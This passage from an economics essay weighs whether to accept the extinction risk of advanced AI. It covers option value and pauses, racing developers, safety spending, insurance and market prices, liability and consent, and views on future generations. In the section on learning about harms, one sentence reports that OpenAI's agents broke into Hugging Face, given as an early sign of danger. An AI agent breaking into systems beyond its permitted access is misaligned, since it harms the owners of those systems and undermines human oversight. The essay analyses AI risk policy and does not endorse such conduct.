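Most of the break-even probabilities so far compare using advanced AI now with never using it. They rely on the argument's fourth premise, that people can only accept or refuse the gamble as it stands. But a society that refuses today can still accept in ten years, when it may know more, and it can spend money in the meantime to make AI safer. Accepting the gamble now can therefore be a mistake even if it passes the break-even test.

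### Option value

Suppose the whole future is worth 100 units of welfare without AI, 125 with safe AI and 0 if AI causes extinction. The break-even extinction probability is 1 − 100/125, or 20%. If the actual probability is 10%, going ahead now has an expected value of 0.9 × 125 = 112.5, which is higher than the 100 units without AI.

Now suppose that about 11 years of testing would show whether the AI is deadly. People who waited would use a safe AI and reject a deadly one. The delay would cost them a fifth of the gain from AI at a discount rate of 2%, so a safe AI would be worth 120 instead of 125. The expected value of waiting is

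0.9 × 120 + 0.1 × 100 = 118,

which beats going ahead now by 5.5. Economists call this gain option value: what people gain by delaying an irreversible choice until they know more. Going ahead at once is best only if the extinction probability is below

cost of delay ÷ (cost of delay + value without AI) = 5 ÷ 105, or about 4.8%.

Being able to wait lowers the acceptable risk from 20% to less than 5%, even though AI's danger and people's preferences are unchanged.

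Waiting is better than going ahead only if the tests catch more than 45% of deadly systems. If they caught none, people would face the same gamble 11 years later and lose 4.5 units by waiting.

The idea comes from environmental economics. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher set it out in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). Henry reached it independently in *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974) while studying a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain benefits with their averages will make irreversible choices too often, even if they are risk-neutral. Fisher showed in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997) that the information gained by waiting never has a negative value, though the losses from delay may be greater than that value.

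Fisher also showed that finance theorists find the same value in postponing an investment. A firm that could build a factory now or later holds something like a call option, which is a right to buy a share later at a fixed price. Building the factory uses up the option, so the expected earnings have to cover the option's value as well as the construction cost. On this point the comparison with investors favours caution, because under standard investment theory they should turn down some projects that look profitable on average.

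Option value isn't always large. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which it mattered much less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth. The chapter also points out that waiting can itself do irreversible harm, since the planet keeps warming while governments wait for better climate science.

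Delaying AI does irreversible harm because people die of diseases it might have cured, and this is Bostrom's main reason for keeping delays short. A larger medical gain raises the acceptable risk, but less than one might expect. When Jones assumed that AI would halve the death rate, he got a break-even probability of 29% at γ = 2. If waiting 11 years would again forfeit a fifth of the gain and reveal whether the AI was deadly, going ahead at once would make sense only if the risk were below about 8%. People who also give future generations full weight may think even a very long delay is a small loss compared with extinction.

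### Adopting a dangerous technology slowly

In practice, people would learn about the danger gradually. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. In the main example, there is a 20% chance that the new technology will eventually cause a disaster, which would arrive after 20 years on average. Half of the sectors using it then could not switch back and would suffer damage worth one to five times their output. The damage grows as the technology becomes more capable.

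Each year without a disaster makes one less likely. After 20 quiet years, the chance that a disaster is still coming has fallen from 20% to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. A sector should switch once

extra output now > μ × λ × η × loss if it gets stuck.

Here μ is the current chance that a disaster is coming, λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive (5%), and η is the chance that the sector could not switch back (50%). The loss is the present value of what the old technology would have produced, plus the damage, minus what the new technology produces.

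Society should take about 40 years to adopt the new technology throughout the economy if it adds 0.6 percentage points to growth, and almost 60 years if it adds 1.8 points. Faster growth therefore justifies more caution, the opposite of what the risk-premium argument would suggest. One reason is that a faster-improving technology does more damage when it goes wrong. The other is that with faster growth, more of the benefit comes in the distant future, so a few years' delay loses a smaller share of it.

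The planner in this model is risk-neutral, so the caution doesn't depend on γ. It holds only when the damage would be large. In sectors where a disaster would do less harm than the technology does good, faster growth calls for faster adoption.

Acemoglu and Lensman expect private firms to adopt the technology too early, because firms bear only part of the damage. They suggest taxing its use, or banning it in the most dangerous sectors until the risk is low enough.

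Their disaster is much milder than extinction, since it leaves an economy running and people able to change course. They also assume that people learn at the same speed however little they use the technology. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, shows that this assumption matters. If regulators discover harms only by watching people use AI, faster adoption is generally better because it reveals problems sooner. The case for faster adoption is even stronger if people can stop using AI once they see the harm.

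Gans's argument works well for harms that start small, such as bias in hiring software. It can even apply to dangerous systems that show signs of danger early, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. But it can't justify learning about extinction by trial and error. Using AI more widely helps only if a deadly system would show signs of danger before it could kill everyone.

### Pausing for safety research

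Waiting is also useful if researchers spend the time making AI safer. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Houlden added a pause to Jones's model. Consumption grows by 2% a year during the pause and by 30% a year once people switch the AI on. A six-month pause lowers the hazard rate from 1% a year to either 0.95% or 0.9%.

The pause raised welfare in only a few of the cases Houlden tried. It helped when γ was low and either the discount rate was low or the pause achieved the larger cut in risk. The largest gain was 3.27% in the value of the whole future, while some of the losses were around 0.4%.

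A higher γ usually makes people more cautious, but here it weakens the case for a pause. This is probably in part because a planner with a high γ doesn't run the AI for long, so a pause has much less danger to remove. With 30% growth and a 1% hazard rate, under Jones's rule, the planner switches the AI off after about five years at γ = 2, compared with 80 years at γ = 1.

Houlden also calculated the best length of pause. When safety research cut the hazard rate by about 10% a year, the best pause was five years in one case, which lowered the rate to 0.6%, and 13 years in another, which lowered it to 0.27%. In many other cases, not pausing appeared best. But in August 2025 Houlden added a note that the code had an error and that correcting it made pausing the best choice in more cases, so the original results understate the case for pausing.

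When to pause depends on how researchers learn. In the main scenario of *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a one-month pause at the start of a rapid takeoff in AI's abilities would raise the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 50% to about 56%. If companies also moved computing power from ordinary research to safety, the chance would rise to about 65%. The benefit shrinks as the takeoff continues, and after about 16 months a pause does more harm than good, because by then people are already living with a dangerous system and there is little danger left to prevent.

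Bostrom gives the opposite advice, to pause late, mainly because he expects faster learning once the system exists. A late pause can be better if he is right about that and the system is safe to keep and study during the pause.

A company that pauses alone may lose its lead. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a leader and a follower, and in its main scenario the follower overtakes the leader after 12 months. The table gives the probability of a global catastrophe, a broader category than extinction, for two speeds of takeoff.

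| What the developers do | 18-month takeoff | 36-month takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 87% |
| Only the leader pauses, at the best time | 29% | 49% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 6.7% | 26% |
| Both pause for 36 months | 2.3% | 10% |

The risk levels depend heavily on the scenario, and few people think a race is 80% likely to end in catastrophe, so the differences between rows are more informative. In this model, a pause by the leader alone removes much of the risk, so pausing can help even when there are rivals. A joint pause is far better but gets harder to maintain, because the time needed to catch up falls from 12 months at the start to less than six after two years.

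Jones described the race as "a classic prisoner's dilemma" in an interview with Gilson (2026), because each company does what seems best for itself and all end up worse off. He suggested that international agreements might control advanced AI as they do nuclear weapons, but thought this could be harder than preventing nuclear war if billions of people had access to the technology.

### What the Covid-19 pandemic suggests about spending

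In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones assumes that companies will build advanced AI and asks how much people should pay to make it safer. He starts with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. In response, Americans cut back on work, travel and shopping, which cost nearly 4% of GDP. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade or two is at least as large, so giving up a similar share of GDP might be reasonable. Jones doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount to give up for Covid-19, and he notes that the pandemic was fairly short.

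His model has a single danger at the end of a ten-year period. Until then, people divide their income between consumption and safety. They should increase safety spending until the last dollar does as much good by lowering the probability of extinction as it would if consumed.

The hardest part is deciding how well the spending works. Jones assumes that the extinction probability is 1% if nobody spends anything, and that money can remove at most half of it. Spending the equivalent of one year's GDP removes half of that removable part, a second year's worth removes half of what is left, and so on. If *n* is total spending measured in years of GDP, then

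extinction probability = 0.5% + 0.5% × (1/2)ⁿ.

With these assumptions, γ = 2 and a life worth $10 million, Jones calculates that the best plan is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the extinction probability from 1% to 0.67%. The calculation gives no weight to future generations. If people also cared about one future generation as large as today's population, the best spending level would rise to 29.5% of GDP.

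Jones has no evidence for most of these inputs, so he ran the model 10 million times with different values. The extinction probability varied from 0% to 2%, and the share of that risk that spending could remove varied from none to all. Again with no weight on future people, the best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year, and it was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs. When he let the extinction probability go as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7%.

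In 33.1% of the original runs, spending nothing was best. In these runs the danger was very small, or money did little to reduce it, or both. With the other baseline values unchanged, spending nothing is best if the extinction probability is only 0.1%, or if spending is only a fifth as effective.

### A problem with the size of the estimate

The 15.8% figure is too high by Jones's own valuation of life. At that valuation, removing the entire 1% risk is worth about 12% of GDP a year if people pay for it over ten years. His baseline plan costs more than that and removes only a third of the risk.

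The problem seems to be how the model handles time. It uses all ten years of spending to reduce the risk, but counts only one year as a cost. If all ten years count as a cost, the best amount under the same formula is zero until the extinction probability passes about 2.4%. It is about 8% of GDP a year at a probability of 5%, and 15.8% at 10%. Jones's headline figure therefore fits someone who shares Hubinger's estimate much better than someone who puts the risk at 1%. The 8.1% average would also fall, and the best amount would be zero in more of the runs.

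His more modest recommendation, to spend at least 1% of GDP a year, is easier to defend. Over ten years it would cost about $8,500 per person. If each life is valued at $10 million, the spending would pay for itself if it lowered the probability of extinction by 0.085 percentage points, or about 1 in 1,200. Someone who thinks the risk is 1% would need to believe that roughly $3 trillion could reduce it by a twelfth.

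### A cheaper set of measures

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, are far more optimistic about how much spending can reduce the risk. They consider nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI together, and define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. Using published estimates of these risks, they put an average American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next decade at about 1%.

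They propose measures such as vaccine research, monitoring wastewater for new diseases, nuclear arms control and AI safety research. Together, they expect these measures to cost the United States less than $400 billion over the decade and lower the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. In Jones's baseline, the same reduction in extinction risk would cost about $9 trillion, more than 20 times as much.

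A reduction of 0.1 points would save 181,500 American lives on average. Shulman and Thornley value each life at $7 million, the low end of the range used by the US Department of Transportation, and discount the benefit at 7% a year for ten years. The benefit is then worth $646 billion, of which $517 billion goes to people alive today. They consider a reduction of 0.5 points more realistic. If they use that figure, value each life at $11.8 million and discount at 3%, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

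The weak point is the estimate of how much the measures would reduce risk, which is their own judgement. They ask readers to imagine 1,000 versions of the world that fit what we know today, and to consider whether the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of them. That seems a low bar for the whole set of measures, but most of the money would go to preventing pandemics. Their budget allows at most $10 billion for AI safety and governance. On their cautious assumptions, this spending would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000.

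So a government doesn't need to accept Jones's very large figures, or care about distant generations, to find some AI safety research worth funding. How much more it should spend depends on how quickly the returns fall after the first few billion dollars, which nobody has measured.

### Whether money can buy safety

The economist Danial Lashkari raised this doubt in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, his response to Jones's paper. In the pandemic, people knew what they were giving up and which deaths they were trying to prevent, but it is much less clear what spending on AI safety would consist of. He also notes that many AI safety proposals would slow AI's development, so the cost may include lost growth as well as money. For comparison, he puts American spending on preventing climate change at 0.6 to 1.2% of GDP.

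Gans goes further in a report on the conference where Jones presented the paper. He thinks the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligence is to slow AI's progress dramatically, and he doesn't expect this to happen because AI is too valuable. Shulman and Thornley would dispute the first claim, since they think governments can usefully fund research on aligning AI and on understanding how it works internally. Even if Gans is right that progress won't slow dramatically, that doesn't show that going ahead is worth the risk.

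Gans also passed on an objection by the economist Judith Chevalier, based on US spending on asteroid defense. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, estimates that about $3 billion of spending has halved the risk of an asteroid destroying all or a large part of the country. Over ten years, this lowers each American's risk of death by about 1 in 83,000 and saves roughly 4,000 lives on average. The government therefore paid about $750,000 per life saved, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones's model would use over the same period.

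If $750,000 were the right value, Shulman and Thornley's measures would fail their cautious test, because the benefits would be worth only about $70 billion. They would still narrowly pass under the more optimistic assumptions, with benefits of about $510 billion.

But the asteroid figure is weak evidence of how much people value a life. A government that pays $750,000 to save a life values that life at $750,000 or more. Its spending implies a lower valuation than Jones's only if it turned down the chance to save more lives at a similar price. Chevalier assumes that more money would have bought more safety at the same rate, but acknowledges that this may be wrong. She also cites a survey in which only 9% of Americans opposed asteroid defence by NASA, so the low spending may reflect how poorly people judge very small risks.

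Chevalier accepts Jones's main conclusion that society should invest significantly in reducing the danger from AI, but she is more concerned about who would pay. A country that deflects an asteroid protects everyone, including countries that contributed nothing, and hardly any outside the United States and Europe have contributed. AI safety research could have the same problem. If rich countries slow AI down instead, poorer countries with more to gain from growth might speed it up and undo some of the benefit. Shulman and Thornley point out that sharing the cost would help. On their cautious figures, a $1 trillion programme that lowered the risk by 0.1 points would be too expensive for the United States alone, but could be worthwhile for a group of countries that split the bill.

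## A loss that strikes everyone at once: insurance, market prices and consent

The argument's fifth premise is that the people who bear the risk get the reward, and that market prices show how much reward is enough. Both are roughly true of shareholders, who choose what to buy, collect the returns and can see what other people demand for taking the same risk. But extinction would also kill people who own nothing, and market prices are a poor guide to that risk because buyers, sellers and insurers would all die together.

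### Separate risks and common risks

About one house in 300 catches fire each year, according to Andrew Leigh's lecture, published by the Australian Treasury. If a fire costs $300,000, the average yearly loss is $1,000 per house. An insurer that covers 300 houses expects one fire a year but has about a 26% chance of two or more, which would ruin it if it had collected only $1,000 from each owner. An insurer that covers 300,000 houses expects 1,000 fires and will rarely see more than 1,070, so it can charge slightly over $1,000 and almost always pay every claim.

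This works because the fires are separate risks, which strike people independently. If the same 300,000 houses stood on an island with a volcano that had a 1 in 300 chance each year of destroying them all, each owner would face the same danger as before, and the average loss would still be $1,000. But the volcano is a common risk, which strikes everyone at once. The insurer would collect $300 million a year and could suddenly owe $90 billion, and signing up more islanders would only increase the amount it could owe. The islanders could still get cover by paying insurers elsewhere, who can pool the volcano risk with the risks of earthquakes and storms in other places.

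Humanity as a whole has no outside insurer. No sensible person would buy a policy against extinction, because nobody would be left to pay or collect. Diversification fails for the same reason. An investor can spread money over hundreds of companies so that the failure of one hardly matters, but no mix of assets helps if all their owners are dead.

### Why extinction earns no equity premium

If extinction would make every asset worthless, the fear of it can't explain why shares return more than safe debt. This follows from the condition for assets that people are content to own. When there is a yearly hazard rate *h* of extinction, that condition becomes

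u′(consumption today) = β × (1 − h) × E[u′(consumption next year) × R, if humanity survives].

An extinction risk of h reduces the value of every asset in the same proportion, to 1 − h times what it was. For investors to keep holding an asset, its gross return in years when people survive must therefore be 1/(1 − h) times what it was before. Suppose that consumption is unchanged and that, without extinction risk, safe debt would pay 1% and shares 7%.

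| Hazard rate | Return on safe debt | Return on shares | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% | 7.0% | 6.0 |
| 1% | 2.0% | 8.1% | 6.1 |
| 5% | 6.3% | 12.6% | 6.3 |

The returns on shares and bonds both rise by about the hazard rate. The gap between them widens only slightly, and it wouldn't widen at all if returns compounded continuously instead of yearly. Chow and colleagues also conclude that extinction can't help explain the equity premium, because it sets the return on both shares and bonds to −100%.

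Even if shareholders spent the whole Cold War expecting a nuclear war to kill everyone, none of the six percentage points they earned above the return on safe debt compensated them for that danger.

Barro's model of rare disasters supports the same conclusion. In it, the part of the premium that comes from disasters is proportional to 1 − q, where q is the chance that safe debt also loses value when a disaster strikes. He sets q at 0.4 because governments often inflated away their debts in major wars. If q were 1, so that safe debt always fell by the same proportion as output in a disaster, his 3.6-point premium at γ = 4 would drop to 0.16 points, the same as in a world without disasters.

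Barro mentioned the end of the world while answering an objection from Mehra and Prescott. They argued that if fear of disaster moved interest rates as Rietz's theory implied, rates should have responded to the Cuban missile crisis, and that they did not. Barro replied that a greater chance of nuclear war makes both disaster and default more likely, "especially if it led to the end of the world!" The two effects push the safe rate in opposite directions. He added in a footnote that shareholders might lose their property too, but his model leaves out that possibility, and he did not work out the case in which everyone dies.

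Extinction can't be treated as an extreme version of Barro's disasters, because it moves the safe interest rate in the opposite direction. At γ = 4, a dollar is worth 16 times as much to someone who has lost half their consumption, and 10,000 times as much to someone who has lost nine-tenths of it. People who fear such losses will therefore accept a low return on safe savings. When Barro raises the yearly chance of disaster from 1.7% to 2.5%, the expected safe rate falls from 3.5% to −0.7%. After extinction a dollar is worth nothing, so people who fear extinction have less reason to save, and the safe rate rises. An AI that might either wreck the economy or kill everyone would therefore push interest rates both ways.

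### What interest rates could reveal

Chow and colleagues propose using interest rates to forecast advanced AI. People who expect to be much richer in twenty years have little reason to save now, and neither do people who expect to be dead. Either belief reduces saving and raises the real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation. In the simplest version,

real interest rate = discount rate + hazard rate + γ × growth of consumption.

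With logarithmic utility, a discount rate of 1%, growth of 1% and no extinction risk, the interest rate is 2%. If growth rose to 30%, the interest rate would be 31%.

To test the link with growth, they used bonds whose payments rise with inflation and professional forecasts for 89 countries. When forecasters expected one extra percentage point of growth over the next ten years, real rates were about half a point higher on average, with estimates ranging from 0.2 to 1 point. On that evidence, investors who came to expect 10% growth instead of 2% would push rates up by about four points. But changes in expected growth accounted for at most a tenth of the changes in rates.

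The paper's evidence on the fear of death is indirect. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. Americans who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which typically kills by about 60, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. In both cases, the risk was of dying while everyone else lived on. For a danger to everyone, the paper relies mainly on studies of nuclear war. One study of 19 rich countries in the 1980s found that people saved less where they thought war was more likely. But even nuclear war would probably leave survivors, as the paper points out.

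At the end of 2022, ten-year inflation-linked bonds in the United States yielded 1.6%. The past relationship between rates and growth would predict average growth of 2.6% over the next decade, though Chow and colleagues warn against taking this figure seriously. The yield then climbed to about 2.5% in October 2023 and was close to 2% for most of 2024 and 2025. It had been around −1% in 2021, but most of the rise came during 2022, while the Federal Reserve was fighting inflation. A yield of 2% is also well below the 3.8% average that Barro reports for January 1997 to August 2001. So up to 2025, bond investors as a group don't seem to have expected explosive growth within ten years.

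Investors could still have feared extinction. A risk of a little over 1% a year, which is Hubinger's estimate, would add only about one percentage point to real interest rates. In Barro's figures, the yield on ten-year US inflation-linked bonds ranged from 1.5% to 4.3% between 1997 and 2005, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points. An extra point from fear of AI would be very hard to detect.

Rates might also fail to rise for other reasons. Chow and colleagues note that faster growth would not discourage saving if AI created new goods that people badly wanted to buy, or if people cared only about how rich they were compared with their neighbours. In some of their models, people who face more uncertainty about their own income save more, so workers who fear losing their jobs to AI could push rates down.

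It is also hard to profit from being right about extinction. Someone who expects a boom can bet against bonds and collect later, but someone who expects extinction can only borrow and spend early. If they borrow $100,000 for ten years at 2%, they will owe about $122,000. A 10% chance of never having to repay it is worth about $12,000 on average, but they will be poorer in the 90% of cases where everyone lives.

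Bond prices would not reveal how much people value being alive, the most important number in the argument, even if investors were perfectly informed. The condition for asset prices contains only u′, the utility of one more dollar. Jones's utility function makes a year of life worth six years of consumption, and with logarithmic utility, Growiec and Prettner's makes it worth about 11. Investors with either function would value every bond and share identically, so asset prices could not reveal which function they had. Yet under Jones's rule, with 10% growth, investors with his function would accept an extinction risk of up to 1.7% a year, while those with Growiec and Prettner's would accept only up to 0.9%.

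The extra pay workers accept for dangerous jobs is better market evidence of how much reward is enough to justify a risk of death, and it is one source for the value of a statistical life. Those workers chose the danger and receive the extra pay.

### Shareholders and bystanders

Hoffman and Goswami (2026), in *How do you price the end of the world?*, considered what risks Anthropic and OpenAI might list when they sold shares to the public, now that fear of extinction had become mainstream. Investors had more familiar worries, all about harms that people can recover from. According to the Clark Center's *AI Risks* (2026), they first feared that AI would work too badly to repay the money spent on it, and then, early in 2026, that it would work so well that it destroyed software companies. By September they were mostly worried about inflated share prices and too much money concentrated in a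 few companies.

Wolfers thinks society stands to lose perhaps quadrillions or quintillions of dollars, and that the trillions investors might lose have "too few zeros" to matter in comparison. Quadrillions is about right even if we count only Americans, whose lives are worth about $3.4 quadrillion in total at $10 million each.

The possible gains are also far larger than any company's value. In *One Quadrillion Dollars*, Wolfers and Vanek Smith (2026) start from Anthropic's valuation of $1.5 trillion when it went public in November. They then suppose that AI permanently raises American productivity by half, adding $15 trillion a year. At a 5% interest rate, that income is worth $300 trillion today, or 200 times Anthropic's valuation.

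If everyone shared such a gain equally, the first part of the fifth premise would hold. Under Jones's formula with γ = 2, an immediate and permanent 50% rise in everyone's consumption would justify an extinction risk of about 5%, ignoring growth that would have happened anyway. But Wolfers expects most of the gain to go to the owners of the scarce inputs, possibly just a few people, if nobody intervenes. He writes that "a market creates an equilibrium, not a moral judgement". A worker whose wages stayed flat would face the same risk of death as the owners without receiving any of the gain.

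Shareholders can also sell, which protects them from a fall in the share price but not from extinction. They share the risk of extinction with everyone else, but they chose to take part, and they own some of the gains.

Most shareholders also have limited liability, so they can lose what they invested but don't have to pay the company's remaining debts. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion has a plan with a 90% chance of doubling its value and a 10% chance of causing $50 trillion of damage. Its shareholders gain $0.8 trillion on average, because their loss stops at $1 trillion. The people it might harm lose $4.9 trillion on average, even if they receive everything the company owns. Shareholders who care only about money will vote for the plan, even though its expected harm to others is much larger than their expected gain.

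In *The Big Whine*, the economist Dean Baker (2026) points out that AI could cause a near-infinite number of catastrophes that would spare humanity but almost certainly destroy the company responsible. That gives companies a strong reason to avoid accidents, but once the damage exceeds what a company is worth, its shareholders lose nothing more if the damage is ten times worse. Unlimited liability would correct this for disasters with survivors, but not for extinction, because no courts or people would remain.

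### The missing market for survival

Leigh argues that reducing extinction risk benefits society much more than it benefits whoever pays for it. Suppose a company worth $1.5 trillion could spend $1 billion on safety and lower the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000. At $10 million per life, this reduction would be worth $34 billion to Americans alone. It would protect only $15 million of expected value for the company's shareholders, and counting the lives of 5,000 employees would add just $500,000. The company's own benefit would be less than 2% of what it spent, although the benefit to Americans would be 34 times the spending.

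As with asteroid defence, everyone benefits whether they contribute or not, so each person and each country would rather let others pay. In most markets, which don't have this problem, people who stood to gain $34 billion could easily raise $1 billion between them. Future people, who may have the most at stake, can't contribute. Leigh adds that companies profit from making AI more capable, while much of the benefit from safety research goes to their rivals, so they invest too much in capability and too little in safety. Governments have weak incentives too, because voters rarely reward them for preventing a disaster.

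Governments could respond by charging developers for the risk they impose. Developers would have to pay in advance, since nobody could collect compensation after extinction. At $10 million per life, a company that exposed Americans to a 1% extinction risk would owe each of them $100,000. The total would be $34 trillion, more than 20 times what Anthropic was worth when it went public. If Anthropic's owners gave the entire company to the American public, each person would get about $4,400, enough to cover a risk of about 1 in 2,300, and people in other countries would get nothing.

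Such a charge would give developers a strong reason to make their systems safer, since halving the risk would halve the bill. But someone would have to estimate the risk, and a developer who thought it was one in a million would dispute an official estimate of 1%. Developers might also offer to pay out of the wealth that AI will create. It is easy to promise some share of a very rich future, so this would be a real payment only if people could enforce it.

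Money also can't compensate everyone. At γ = 2, Jones's formula implies that no sum would persuade an average American to accept an extinction risk above 14%. For someone who consumes ten times as much, the limit is 1.4%. If developers needed every person's agreement, the richest people could block a 2% risk however much the developers offered them.

Courts could instead make AI developers pay extra damages when their systems cause harm that could easily have been far worse, as the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The extra damages would cover the risk of that larger disaster. Suppose an accident caused $100 million in harm but had a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone. Counting only American lives, the extra damages would be $340 billion. The threat of such damages might change how companies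 behave, provided that dangerous systems tend to cause smaller accidents first.

Requiring everyone's consent would stop far more than AI. Planes fly over people who never agreed to the small chance of a crash, and most of them accept this because they also benefit from air travel and because governments they can vote out regulate it. A similar case for AI would need widely shared gains and some public authority over the risk. Coxon's complaint that private companies should not decide alone is about public authority. Those who want to go ahead can reply that delay also harms people without their consent, including patients whom AI might have cured. The people put at risk and the people harmed by delay both have a claim to be heard, which is a reason for a public decision and gives neither the company nor its critics a right to decide alone.

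### Whether it is worse for everyone to die together

Suppose one policy will certainly kill a random 10% of people, and another has a 10% chance of killing everyone and a 90% chance of killing no one. With eight billion people alive, both cause 800 million deaths on average, and each person has a 10% chance of dying. Jones's planner treats them as equally bad. Jones acknowledges that many people instinctively disagree, and that following their instincts could lower the acceptable extinction probability.

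How far the break-even probability falls depends on how much worse common death is. Suppose a planner thinks that everyone dying together is twice as bad as the same number of separate deaths. With γ = 2 and 10% growth, this assumption lowers the break-even probability from 4.9% to about 2.5%. If AI also halves the ordinary death rate, the same assumption lowers the break-even probability from 29% to about 17%.

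Economists and decision theorists call this attitude catastrophe aversion, and it conflicts with a common idea of fairness. Ralph Keeney, a decision analyst, demonstrated the conflict in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980). In a simple case, one person will certainly die and another is perfectly safe. Many people would think it fairer to give each an independent 50% chance of dying. There would then be a 25% chance that both die, a 50% chance that one does and a 25% chance that neither does. The average is still one death, but a catastrophe-averse person would reject the fairer arrangement because both people could die.

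Keeney's result doesn't settle the choice between the two policies, because everyone's risk is equal under both. But their outcomes can still differ in fairness. The policy that certainly kills 10% leaves 7.2 billion survivors, many of them grieving, who escaped because others were killed instead. Under the other policy everyone shares the same fate, with a 10% chance that all die and a 90% chance that nobody does. Someone who could not bear to outlive their family might well prefer that.

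In *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (2017), Christoph Rheinberger and Nicolas Treich reviewed studies of whether people are averse to catastrophe and found more evidence that they aren't than that they are. When the expected number of deaths is the same, people often don't mind one large accident more than many small ones. Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff had earlier argued, in *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* (1984), that the number of deaths is a poor guide to how strongly society reacts. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant killed nobody but transformed the nuclear industry, because people took it as a warning of worse to come.

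This evidence counts against a general rule that large death tolls deserve extra weight. It is much less relevant to extinction, because every accident in these studies leaves a society that can bury the dead, look after their children and learn from what went wrong. A person can be indifferent between one crash that kills 100 people and 100 crashes that kill one each, and still think it matters enormously whether humanity survives. But their reason must be something other than the number killed, such as the loss of future generations or of everything the dead cared about.

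## Future generations and the long-run chance of survival

The sixth premise is that we can decide whether the gamble is worth taking by counting only people now alive, or by discounting the future at an ordinary rate. Bostrom's 2026 calculations counted only living people. Most of Jones's used an effective discount rate of 2%, which gives distant generations little weight. If later generations count for more, extinction is a far greater loss. But AI's benefits may also be far greater if they last, so rejecting the premise doesn't always lower the acceptable risk.

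### Parfit's three outcomes

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Derek Parfit*, everyone agrees that each is worse than the one before, but most people think the bigger difference is between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much bigger.

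With eight billion people alive, a war that killed 99% of them would kill 7.92 billion, and a war that killed everyone would kill 80 million more. If only deaths matter, going from peace to the first war is 99 times as bad as going from the first war to the second. But the 80 million survivors of the first war could rebuild. If humanity then lasted another million years, with 100 million births a year, the second war would also prevent 100 trillion lives.

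The Psychologist describes a study that put a version of this comparison to members of the British public, with 80% of people dying in the smaller catastrophe. Fewer than a quarter thought the difference between that catastrophe and extinction was the greater one. Yet participants strongly agreed that people have a moral obligation to prevent extinction. Most people seem to care whether humanity survives but to give unborn generations far less weight than Parfit's answer requires.

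### People who might never exist

On the total view, the lost welfare of people who would have been born counts in full. This supports Parfit's answer about the two wars, but Parfit also found the main difficulty with the total view.

A thought experiment from Parfit begins with a billion people who each have a welfare of 100. Another billion are then added, each with a welfare of 50, whose lives are worth living and who affect nobody else. It is hard to believe that adding them makes the world worse. If the first group then falls to 80 and the second rises to 80, the worse-off people gain more than the better-off people lose, so the change looks like an improvement. But the result is two billion people at 80 instead of a billion at 100, which many people would call worse than the starting point. These three judgements can't all be true, which Parfit calls the Mere Addition Paradox.

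A supporter of the total view can accept that two billion people at 80 are better. But the same steps then lead to preferring four billion people who are slightly worse off, and eventually an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion.

The paradox is about choosing between a larger population and a happier one. Extinction leaves no population, so someone can reject the total view and still think the end of human history would be terrible. But they have no obvious number to put into a calculation like Jones's.

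On the person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway. Extinction then harms the people it kills, but nobody is worse off for never having been born. This view has trouble even with future people who will exist. In Parfit's *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, a lazy technician fails to check a tank of nuclear waste, and the leak kills and injures thousands of people two centuries later. The same people would probably have been born if the technician had checked the tank, so they are clearly worse off. But as Bostrom (2003) explains in a footnote to *Astronomical Waste*, most choices that greatly affect the future also change who is born, because different sperm fertilise different eggs.

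Suppose reckless AI development leaves billions of people in 2200 with lives only just worth living, while a careful approach would have led to different, happy people. The reckless choice makes none of those billions worse off, because without it they would never have existed. Under the person-affecting view, its effect on people in 2200 is therefore no reason to object to it. Few people would accept that, so the view is a weak basis for ignoring everyone who isn't alive yet.

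### Safety and speed when the future is large

Bostrom applied the total view to the settlement of space. He estimated that our local cluster of galaxies contains about 10¹³ stars and supposed that each could support ten billion people. Each second of delay in settling them would then mean the loss of more than ten trillion potential lives, or about 10²⁹ if the inhabitants were minds running on computers.

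Bostrom concluded that utilitarians should follow one rule, "Minimize existential risk!", even though this argument seems to favor developing technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years. If the future lasts a billion years, a delay of ten million years loses 1% of it, which is as bad as adding one percentage point to the chance of losing all of it. People could realistically cause a delay of only years or decades, so even a tiny gain in safety outweighs it.

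He assumed that nobody discounts the future. At a discount rate of 2%, cutting the risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of only about six months.

The argument also supports only delaying AI, not giving it up permanently. If people could never settle other stars without advanced AI, a supporter of the total view who had to choose between AI now and no AI ever should accept almost any risk short of certain extinction. If AI could come a century later and be slightly safer, the same person should wait. The risk that the total view justifies therefore depends on whether AI could still be developed later.

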